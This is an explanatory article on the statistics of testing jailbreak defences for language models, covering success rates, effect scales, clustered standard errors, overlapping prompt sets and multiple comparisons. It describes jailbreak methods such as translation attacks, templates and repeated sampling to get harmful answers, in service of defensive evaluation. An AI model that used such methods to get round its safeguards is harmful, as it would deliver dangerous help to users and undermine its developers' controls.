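# Effect sizes and multiple comparisons in AI safety evaluations that are repeatedly revised

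## What is measured when a safeguard is tested

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for bomb-making instructions or a letter of false accusations to someone's employer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer anyway. A safeguard, or defence, is any measure meant to prevent that: a filter on prompts or answers, a step that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model, or further training of the model.

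To learn whether a defence works, researchers attack the same model with and without it and compare how often the attack succeeds. The change in that success rate is the defence's effect size. Teams often have to recompute it after someone adds prompts, replaces the grading program, finds a stronger attack, releases a new version of the model or discovers a bug in the analysis. A team that tests one defence on several models, against several attacks, and repeats the tests at each revision soon has dozens of effect sizes, a few of which will look impressive by chance alone. The team must then report how large the effect is, how uncertain it is, and which claims the results still support after so many comparisons.

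Much of the field does not yet state uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

A test starts with a short list of prompts, each requesting one harmful task. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and cite papers that used as few as 40. The prompts are not a random sample of the harmful things people ask for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, chose its list. It ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely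 and took the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, 264 in all, preferring short, clear prompts that attacks could easily transform. This method favours requests that most models refuse and a few do not, so an attack has many refusals to overcome.

Each request can be worded in many ways. It can be sent to the model plainly, in translation, inside a story, or with a string of odd characters at the end. The attacker is the person or program that produces these versions, and attackers differ greatly in how many tries they get. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) covers eight attacks. One uses a fixed science-fiction template and draws a single answer per request, while another rephrases the request repeatedly and can draw up to 25 answers.

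The model then answers under particular settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). At commonly used temperatures, the model can refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next.

Finally, a judge labels each answer harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a small classifier or a language model working from written criteria. The MLCommons judge is a group of language models that rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives usable help. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. Judges make mistakes, and their error rate can vary between attacks and between models.

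The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge scores as having drawn a harmful answer. A defence test needs two of these rates, so the team runs each prompt once without the defence and once with it. If the attack fails both times or succeeds both times, the pair shows no effect of the defence. If the attack succeeds only without the defence, the defence stopped it. An attack may also succeed only with the defence, because answers vary from run to run and a defence that rewrites prompts may occasionally turn a garbled attack into a clear one. The team measures the effect of the defence by comparing the number of prompts with each of these last two outcomes.

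Much published work uses a similar paired design but compares different conditions. MLCommons sends each request to a system plainly and then inside an attack, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Across eight systems, Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. This gap measures the effect of attacking a system with its defences in place. Measuring the effect of a safeguard requires running the attack again with the safeguard removed.

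### The quantity behind the rate

A success rate of 40% describes one set of prompts, one attacker and one judge. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how the model would fare against attacks after release. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate the *estimand*, and they call the number computed from the data an estimate. For a jailbreak test, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the estimand by a distribution of harmful requests, a criterion of success (which the judge only approximates), the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for combining several attempts into one verdict. For a test of a defence, the estimand must also specify the defence and, if there are several models, how to average over them.

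The rule for combining attempts into a single success rate is easy to overlook, but it can affect the result more than anything else. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three versions of the attack success rate that researchers use. One averages over all attempts, another counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, and a third counts it as broken if any of V variants of the attack succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which rises quickly with K even when p is tiny.

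Chouldechova and colleagues show how the number of answers drawn per request affected one published comparison. An earlier paper had reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, both against Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and selected the one scored as most harmful, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient drew only one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%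 on that model, though with a different judge.

Evaluators also choose whether to measure performance on the test's own prompts or on similar prompts more broadly. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The best estimates of the two may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the test could have included different questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak. For a safeguard, generalized accuracy is usually more relevant, since attackers will not keep to the test's prompts. Even generalized accuracy may be optimistic because, as Beyer and colleagues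 note, real-world prompts need not resemble those in a benchmark.

### What a revision changes

A revision is any change to the data, judge, attack, model or analysis after someone has reported a result. Five kinds are common.

- More prompts: the team adds requests, or new wordings of old ones, or draws from a different pool. MLCommons took the requests for its current release from a public practice set and intends to draw later ones from a private set.
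- A new judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges whose designers had different definitions of a successful jailbreak. The change in the rate can be enormous. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% according to a language model that rates how specific and convincing the answer is.
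- A new attack, which includes an old attack with new settings or a different number of tries. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the success rate of an attack's best single setting with the share of prompts that all the tested settings break between them, and finds gaps of 18 to 33 points.
- A new model version. This can be a full retraining or something that looks like housekeeping. In one test by Beyer and colleagues, storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at lower numerical precision took an attack's success rate from 77% to 71%.
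- A corrected analysis. Someone fixes a bug, drops faulty data or replaces the statistical test. MLCommons left one of its twelve attacks out of the results after finding that its judge could not handle it.

A revision can also change several parts of a test at once. The gap in the MLCommons benchmark fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 points in the current version, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge all changed between the releases. Whether earlier evidence still counts after a revision depends on which parts of the estimand did not change.

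### Three scales for one effect

Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 20%. Medicine has long experience with yes-or-no outcomes like this, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, group the measures for them into differences and ratios. The *risk difference* is the new rate minus the old one, or −20 percentage points. The *risk ratio* is the new rate divided by the old one, or 0.5. The *odds ratio* is the new odds divided by the old odds, where the odds are the chance that the attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. The odds fall from 40/60 to 20/80, so the odds ratio is 0.375.

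Now take a second defence, on a model that was already hard to attack, that lowers the rate from 2% to 1%.

| Scale | 40% to 20% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −20 points | −1 point |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.495 |
| Attack attempts per success prevented | 5 | 100 |

Both effects can be described as halving successful attacks, but on the difference scale one is twenty times the other. This choice of wording also affects doctors. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* recounts that they are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the relative risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, though the two descriptions express the same effect.

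An odds ratio can be misread as a risk ratio. A reader who makes this mistake with 0.375 will believe that the first defence removed 62.5% of successful attacks, when it removed half. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part II* warns surgeons about this misreading. The error is small at low rates, where odds and risks are nearly equal. The risk ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Both defences halve the rate of harmful answers, but if safe answers are counted instead, the first defence raises the rate from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 1.33, while the second raises it from 98% to 99%, a ratio of 1.01. Switching the outcome changes the sign of the risk difference but not its size.

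All three scales rank defences the same way when the defences are tested on one model with one starting rate. When starting rates differ, the scales can give different rankings. A fall from 40% to 20% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 2%, but smaller as a ratio. This matters whenever a study compares a weak model with a strong one.

Percentage points are the better default for reporting the effect of a safeguard. The difference is the average of the prompt-by-prompt changes, so its uncertainty can be calculated directly from the paired data. It is also defined when the undefended model never fails, where a ratio would require division by zero. However, the size of a difference in points depends on the starting failure rate. A defence cannot take 20 points off a model that fails 5% of the time, and relative effects are generally more stable across different starting rates.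 *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines for medical trials, recommends giving both kinds of effect for that reason, and adds that relative effects alone can exaggerate a result when the outcome is rare. Reporting the two underlying rates beside the difference lets readers calculate the relative effects themselves.

Changing the scale does not correct a badly chosen estimand, however. A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 2% to 1% makes a nearly negligible difference against an attacker with a single try. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. By the same arithmetic, a 2% chance becomes 84%, so the defence lowers the chance of success by 24 points for an attacker who tries 90 times. The defence that cut the rate from 40% to 20% does nothing to stop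 that attacker, who almost surely succeeds either way. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same fixed chance, which adaptive attacks and requests of unequal difficulty will violate, but it shows how far the ranking of two defences can depend on the number of tries.

### A constructed example: four models and one defence

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests one defence on four models, A to D. The team uses 100 harmful requests, each worded in 5 ways, for a total of 500 prompts. It runs every prompt on each model once with the defence and once without. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded only without the defence, the share on which it succeeded only with the defence, and the resulting effect.

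| Model | Stopped by the defence | Succeeds only with the defence | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 6% | −20 | 2.37 | −24.6 to −15.4 |
| B | 11% | 6% | −5 | 1.83 | −8.6 to −1.4 |
| C | 8% | 6% | −2 | 1.67 | −5.3 to +1.3 |
| D | 7% | 6% | −1 | 1.61 | −4.2 to +2.2 |

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically move if the team drew a fresh set of prompts and repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for paired results, treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of questions. For model A it works as follows. Score a prompt −1 if the defence stopped the attack, +1 if the attack succeeded only with the defence, and 0 otherwise. That gives 130 prompts at −1, 30 at +1 and 340 at 0, with a mean of (30 − 130)/500 = −0.20. The mean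 of the squared scores is 160/500 = 0.32. Subtract the square of the mean, 0.04, and the variance is 0.28. Divide by 500 and take the square root:

√(0.28 / 500) = 0.0237, or 2.37 points.

(Miller's version divides by 499 at one step instead of 500, which does not alter the second decimal.)

Pairing the two runs by prompt reduces the standard error. Suppose A's two rates are the 40% and 20% used above, and 14% of prompts succeed both times. Treating the runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.83 points, and it would take about 714 prompts per run to bring that down to the paired figure of 2.37. Many analysts ignore the pairing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that filter or alter prompts, helpfully reports its effects in percentage points, but it tests them with a method that treats the prompts as independent and unpaired.

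A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated from its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The 95% describes the procedure, in that about 95% of the intervals built this way over many repeated studies would contain the true value. Small tests give wide intervals. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts, a rate of 50%, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%.

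A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, normally that the defence has no effect on average, were true. Model B's effect is 2.73 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.006) and model C's is 1.20 (p ≈ 0.23), so only B's is statistically significant by the common threshold of 0.05. The defence may still work on C, because C's interval extends to −5.3 points and includes an effect as large as the one estimated for B. Readers can't see this from the p-value alone, which is a good reason to report the interval first. Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations also puts effect sizes and intervals on paired differences ahead of tests.

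A *false positive* is a significant result where the true effect is zero. With a threshold of 0.05, a single test of a useless defence produces one 5% of the time. If a team tests the defence once on each of four models, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. Trying three attacks and two judges on each model makes 24 tests and raises that chance to 71%. Tests that share prompts are not independent, so the exact percentages will differ, but the chance of at least one false positive still grows with the number of tests. Statisticians therefore set one limit on the error rate for a whole set of comparisons, called a *family of tests*. The team has to decide which tests belong in the family. It could be the four tests, one for each model, but if the team reruns them after each of three revisions, it has to decide whether the family now contains four tests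 or sixteen.

All the standard errors in the table are also calculated as if the 500 prompts were independent. But the prompts are five wordings each of only 100 requests, and wordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

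## How much independent evidence a set of attack prompts holds

Observations that tend to agree, such as the five wordings of one request in the running example, form a *cluster*. The fifth wording adds less information than the first, so the standard errors given so far are too small.

### The clustered standard error

Social scientists have long corrected for clusters, and Miller adapted their method to language model tests. The method starts from the fact that the variance of a sum of n scores is the sum of their variances plus the covariance of each score with every other score. Covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together. The covariances are all zero if the prompts are independent, and the ordinary standard error is then correct. If only the requests are independent, the covariances between wordings of the same request remain in the sum.

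Miller estimates each remaining covariance by multiplying the two scores' distances from the average. With s_ic for the score of wording i of request c, and s̄ for the average of all n scores, his formula is:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

When two wordings of a request both score above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive, which increases the standard error. If all wordings of a request always get the same score, each request counts as a single observation. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

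For a test of a defence, Miller's paired version replaces the scores with the differences already used in the running example, such as −1 for a prompt on which the defence stopped the attack. Call each difference d_ic and their average d̄. His formula then simplifies to:

SE²(paired, clustered) = (1/n²) · Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̄)]²

The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each request before squaring, so it matters whether they have the same sign. For model A, the average difference is −0.20. If the defence stopped all five wordings of a request, each deviation is −0.8, so the total is −4 and its square is 16. The ordinary formula squares each deviation before adding and gets 3.2. If the defence stopped one wording and made no difference to the other four, one deviation is −0.8 and the other four are +0.2. They sum to zero, so this request adds nothing to the clustered variance, while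 the ordinary formula gives 0.8.

Miller compared the two standard errors on three published tests, using answers from Anthropic's models. In DROP and RACE-H, groups of questions refer to the same reading passage. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, much like a jailbreak set that repeats its requests in translation. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

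| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent evidence about a model's average score. When two conditions are tested on the same questions, those questions can provide more or less independent evidence about the difference between the conditions than about an average score.

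Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a developer's disclosure that an attack succeeded on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the 95% interval for the share of vulnerable prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad, so readers can't work out the failure rate per answer, which is what users experience. On one of the flagged prompts, the attack worked in about half of the answers, which suggests that failures cluster within prompts.

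The simplest way to handle repeated answers is to average them and treat the average as the prompt's score. Miller shows that the benefit of adding more answers shrinks quickly. If difficulty is spread evenly between prompts that always fail and prompts that never fail, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

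*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that builds on this treatment with a *cluster bootstrap*. The library draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the result each time, and takes the confidence interval from the spread of the results. Miller's threefold ratio came from DROP, where questions share passages, though the paper attributes it to repeated answers.

### The design effect in the running example

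When clusters are of equal size, the correction reduces to one number, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two prompts from the same cluster. Each prompt has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and each partner adds ρ times the variance of a single prompt. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

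Suppose the correlation in the running example is 0.5. With five wordings per request, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The variance triples, the standard errors grow by a factor of 1.73, and the 500 prompts provide as much information as about 167 independent ones.

| Model | Effect (points) | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
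| A | −20 | 2.37 | 4.10 | −28.0 to −12.0 | 0.000001 |
| B | −5 | 1.83 | 3.17 | −11.2 to +1.2 | 0.11 |
| C | −2 | 1.67 | 2.89 | −7.7 to +3.7 | 0.49 |
| D | −1 | 1.61 | 2.79 | −6.5 to +4.5 | 0.72 |

The estimated effects are unchanged, but model B's p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.11. The team can no longer claim that the defence works on B, though the interval still includes reductions of up to 11 points. B's result is no longer significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.24, so the team has to estimate the correlation from its data, which Miller's formula does implicitly.

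Adding requests narrows these intervals more than adding wordings does. With 100 requests and a correlation of 0.5, going from five wordings per request to ten would raise the effective sample size only from 167 to 182, and no number of wordings could raise it above 200. Doubling the number of requests instead would raise it to 333. By Miller's sample-size formula, the team would need about 526 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points on a model like B. At five wordings per request and a correlation of 0.5, that means about 316 requests.

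Measured correlations vary widely between settings. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) finds 0.08 to 0.16 among sessions of AI agents working in the same code repository. For jailbreak attempts at the same request, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) estimates 0.69 on one model and 0.50 on another. Sometimes clustering hardly matters. In Arena data, where people compare pairs of model answers, prompts seldom recur, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median ratio of clustered to ordinary variance of 1.000.

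The design effect for a paired defence test should use the correlation of the *differences* between runs with and without the defence. The 0.69 should not be used directly, because Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated it for whether an attack succeeds, and on the logit scale, which stretches out rates near 0 and 1. Some requests are easy to get answered with or without the defence, and this effect cancels when the analyst subtracts one run from the other. The remaining correlation comes from requests on which the defence works unusually well or badly. It may be much lower than the correlation of the raw outcomes, but a filter that recognises some topics and misses others will keep it high.

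### When there are few requests

The clustered formula needs many clusters, however many prompts each one holds. With few clusters, it tends to underestimate the variance, because it measures deviations from an average computed from the same data, which makes them slightly too small. For a plain average over G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is too low by a fraction 1/G on average, which is 1% for 100 clusters, 5% for 20 and 20% for 5. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) shows that the bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/G in regressions with other variables. The estimate is even less reliable when clusters differ greatly in size or a few of them strongly influence the result.

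With 20 requests, the standard error is also noisy, because it is estimated from only 20 cluster totals. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this noise, so analysts commonly replace it with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. This value is 1.98 for 100 clusters, 2.09 for 20 and 2.78 for 5.

CR2, which Pesaran and Xie call CV2, corrects the bias. Each cluster pulls the fitted result towards itself, which shrinks its own deviations, and CR2 scales them back up according to the strength of that pull. A related correction, CV3, measures each cluster's deviations from a result fitted without that cluster. For a plain average over equal clusters, both corrections multiply the variance by G/(G − 1). They differ when clusters are unequal or the regression has more variables, and Pesaran and Xie cite evidence that tests based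 on CV3 are often more reliable.

In the running example, which has 100 requests, the correction raises model A's standard error only from 4.10 to 4.12. If the team had instead written 25 wordings for each of 20 requests, it would still have 500 prompts, but the design effect at a correlation of 0.5 would be 13. With both corrections, A's interval would run from about −38 to −2 points.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* avoids relying on a theoretical distribution. For a paired defence test it works as follows:

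1. Divide the observed effect by its clustered standard error to get a test statistic.
2. Flip a coin for each request. On tails, reverse the sign of all its differences together, so that wordings which agreed still agree.
3. Recompute the test statistic from the altered data.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the statistic is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

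If the defence has no effect, a request's differences should be about equally likely to have either sign, so the reversed data show what chance alone produces. The method also works poorly with very few clusters. Five requests allow only 32 patterns of coin flips, and two of them always match the observed statistic in size, so the p-value can't fall below 0.0625. With 12 clusters or fewer, analysts can replace the coin flip with a random draw from six values, which gives many more patterns.

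Pesaran and Xie also describe the bootstrap as unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment. This could be a problem if a team defends some requests and leaves others undefended, which is a good reason to run every request both with and without the defense.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, show how much the method can matter with 20 clusters. They studied whether models behave differently when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 items in two wordings each, placed them in three framings and sampled seven answers per version, for 840 answers per model. In one test, they compared OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after further training to see whether the training had changed the effect of the evaluation framing. This test used 1,680 answers but still only 20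 items.

For harmful answers, the clustered formula gave p = 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. For refusals, the two methods gave 0.050 and 0.062. Burnat and Davidson kept 0.025 as their main p-value for harm. They argued that a few resamples with almost no harmful answers had produced unstable standard errors, and that the effect kept the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples.

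That criticism of the bootstrap is fair, but it doesn't make the formula reliable. Using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would by itself raise the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.04. A single item also produced 29 of the trained model's 48 harmful answers, so in practice the evidence on harm comes from far fewer than 20 items. Burnat and Davidson did not try CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. They call the study a pilot and plan to use 480 items in the full version, which would help more than any correction.

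### Requests crossed with templates and models

Many jailbreak tests apply the same attacks to every request. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines 520 requests with six attack templates to make 3,120 prompts. Two of these prompts may be similar because they share a request or a template. Clustering by request accounts only for the similarity that comes from shared requests.

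*Two-way clustering* accounts for both the correlation among prompts that share a request and the correlation among prompts that share a template. The analyst computes the variance once with clusters by request and once with clusters by template, adds the two, and subtracts the ordinary unclustered variance, because the sum counts each prompt's own variance twice.

A small correlation within templates can matter more than a large one within requests, because template clusters are larger. If the five wordings in the running example were fixed templates applied to all 100 requests, there might be a correlation of 0.05 within templates as well as the 0.5 within requests. The variance factor would still be 3 for requests, and it would be 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 for templates. The combined factor would be 3 + 5.95 − 1 = 7.95, raising model A's standard error to 6.67 points. The problems of few clusters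 would also return, since there would be only five templates. Elsewhere, the example assumes that each request has its own five wordings, so the standard error remains 4.10 points.

Even the number of templates can overstate their variety. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies 12 attacks to 808 requests, but five of the attacks are versions of one persuasion method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adjusts for this kind of repetition by measuring what share of their building blocks two attacks have in common, excluding blocks common to all attacks. If k attacks carry equal weight and each pair has similarity r, the effective number of attacks is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), the same arithmetic as the design effect. Twelve attacks with a similarity of 0.5 would count as fewer than two. However, this similarity only describes how the attacks are built, and two attacks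 with no blocks in common may still succeed on the same requests.

The same issue arises when a team puts the same requests to every model. If the 100 requests happen to include many that the defence handles well, the defence's effect will look too large on all four models. Four favourable results are then not four independent confirmations, and an average over the models is less certain than it would seem from their separate standard errors. In a joint analysis of the models, all answers to a given request belong in one cluster, as in Burnat and Davidson's comparison of models on the same 20 items.

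Shared requests make comparisons between models more precise. The defence's effect on A is 15 points larger than on B. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(4.10² + 3.17²) = 5.18 points. If the shared requests give the estimates a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.72 points. A hierarchical model can also handle such designs by estimating the variation due to requests, templates and models together.

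### Prompt sets that share requests

Researchers often test a defence on a second public prompt set to show that the first result was not a fluke. This works only if the second set contains different requests, and Beyer and colleagues say the public sets often overlap. The sizes in the table and the links for HarmBench and JailbreakBench come from *TwinBreak* (2025), which used all four sets. The link between StrongREJECT and AdvBench comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*.

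| Prompt set | Harmful requests | Link to another set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Source of some StrongREJECT requests |
| HarmBench | 200 | Improved version of AdvBench with redundant prompts removed |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Takes part of its requests from HarmBench |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Includes some AdvBench requests |

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced StrongREJECT in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because they found serious shortcomings in the earlier sets. Even so, some of its 313 requests also appear in AdvBench. The *Sparse Autoencoders* team removed these and had 288 left, which implies an overlap of about 25 requests, or 8%.

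Removing identical text leaves some duplicates, since two sets can contain the same request in different words. Requests can also repeat within a set. *TwinBreak* notes that some of AdvBench's 520 prompts are very similar, so AdvBench contains fewer than 520 distinct requests. A set's name does not always identify its contents, either. *TwinBreak* counts 200 requests in HarmBench, while *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses* lists 300.

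Overlap between sets of requests makes false confirmation more likely. If two sets of 100 requests have 50 in common, and the shared requests receive the same scores in both, the two estimated effects have a correlation of 0.5. If a useless defence then produces a significant reduction on the first set by luck, the chance of a significant reduction on the second is about 18%, compared with 2.5% if the sets had no requests in common.

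*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests on HarmBench and describes AdvBench as providing an "additional measure" of robustness. Because the two sets are related, a reader should not count them as two independent tests. A better analysis merges the sets, groups matching requests regardless of set, and clusters by group. To check for replication, the team can report the effect on only the requests in the second set that have no match in the first.

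### When agreement comes from the requests themselves

Two tests can also agree because both contain the same easy and hard requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed encountered this problem in a study of layered safeguards. Developers often stack defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which works best if the defences fail on different requests. If two defences each let through 20% of attacks independently, only 4% pass both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.62, about 14% pass both.

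Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The safeguards included filters on the prompt, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers, and detectors that read the target model's internal activity. They ran an automated search for working attack prompts three times against each safeguard. They then recorded which requests got through each one and calculated the correlation between every pair of safeguards.

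Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair was distinguishable from two runs of the same attack on an undefended model, so these correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards have weaknesses in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed had attacked the model three times with no safeguard, and the correlations between those runs averaged 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this average, by at most 0.026. That excess is small compared with the range of the three undefended correlations, which was 0.094, and with the typical interval for a pair, which was 0.343 wide.

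The difficulty of the requests explains much of the agreement. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on each request without a safeguard. When they held this constant, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The guard model's pairs had correlations below 0.12 because it let only 3% of attacks through, which left almost no variation to compare.

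They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, and on Vicuna with a second kind of attack. They could not distinguish any pair from the undefended level in either case, but difficulty explained less of the agreement.

| Setting | Average correlation between undefended runs | Range of that correlation | Agreement removed by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, first attack | 0.620 | 0.564 to 0.658 | 71% |
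| Llama 2, first attack | 0.304 | 0.171 to 0.504 | 34% |
| Vicuna, second attack | 0.296 | 0.178 to 0.402 | 48% |

The Llama 2 result is weak evidence, because the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation a lot. After two runs, the undefended level was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded. Stopping after two runs would have made the finding look much clearer than the data supported.

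A correlation of 0.6 means the safeguards do not fail independently, but the experiment can't show that similarities between them cause the agreement. The same caution applies to any claim that two attacks, judges or models "agree" on a prompt set. The right baseline is the agreement between two runs of the *same* attack, judge or model on the same requests, rather than a correlation of zero.

### A sample of requests or the whole list

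Clustering by request, like all of Miller's formulas, assumes that the requests represent a larger population. The opposite view is that only the listed requests matter, because nobody drew them at random and the population of "possible harmful requests" has no agreed boundaries. The MLCommons reviewers, for instance, picked their 264 requests deliberately. A developer who has to show that a new release refuses those 264 requests does not need to generalise beyond them.

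If a team is interested only in the requests on its list, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty. The uncertainty comes only from variation between repeated runs on the same requests, caused by random answers, a random attack search or an inconsistent judge. In Miller's evenly spread case, with 500 independent prompts and one answer each, the standard error of the success rate is 2.24 percentage points if the prompts are a sample and 1.83 if they are the whole list. With ten answers per prompt, the standard errors are 1.41 and 0.58. More answers per prompt can bring the whole-list figure arbitrarily close to zero, but they cannot bring the sample figure below 1.29.

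The choice also affects how to read some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results. One safeguard, which sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a vote, lowered attack success from 74% to 65%. Reasoning that the three searches were independent, they pooled three runs of 100 requests into 300 pairs to test this difference, and found p = 0.0003. That reasoning is sound for a claim about these 100 requests, but for a claim about harmful requests in general, the 300 pairs form only 100 clusters, one per request.

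In the worst case, where all three runs give identical results, the p-value would be about 0.03, so this finding would still be significant. Other findings are more fragile. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several stacks of safeguards as a whole, and found that more attacks got through than the separate tests had predicted. The weakest of the five significant results had p = 0.0375, and a correlation of less than 0.1 between runs of the same request would be enough to push it above 0.05.

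The population view is better for most claims about safeguards, since attackers will use their own requests. But the clustered interval only covers requests that the same selection process might have produced, so the uncertainty about real attacks is probably larger, as Beyer and colleagues point out.

When a test uses six named attack templates, a team can reasonably treat the requests as a sample and the templates as fixed. It would then cluster by request alone and limit its claim to those six attacks. Six templates are a poor sample of all possible attacks, and clustering by template would give only six clusters, which would make the interval very unreliable.

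## The case for fixing hypotheses and corrections in advance

Clustered standard errors correct the uncertainty of each comparison, but a team must still decide how many comparisons to allow for. The team in the running example has four, or sixteen if it repeats them after each of three revisions. Clinical researchers settle such questions by *pre-registration*, which means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, the analysis and the list of tests before anyone sees the data. The argument for doing the same when testing safeguards is that an error rate can't be interpreted unless the list of tests was fixed in advance.

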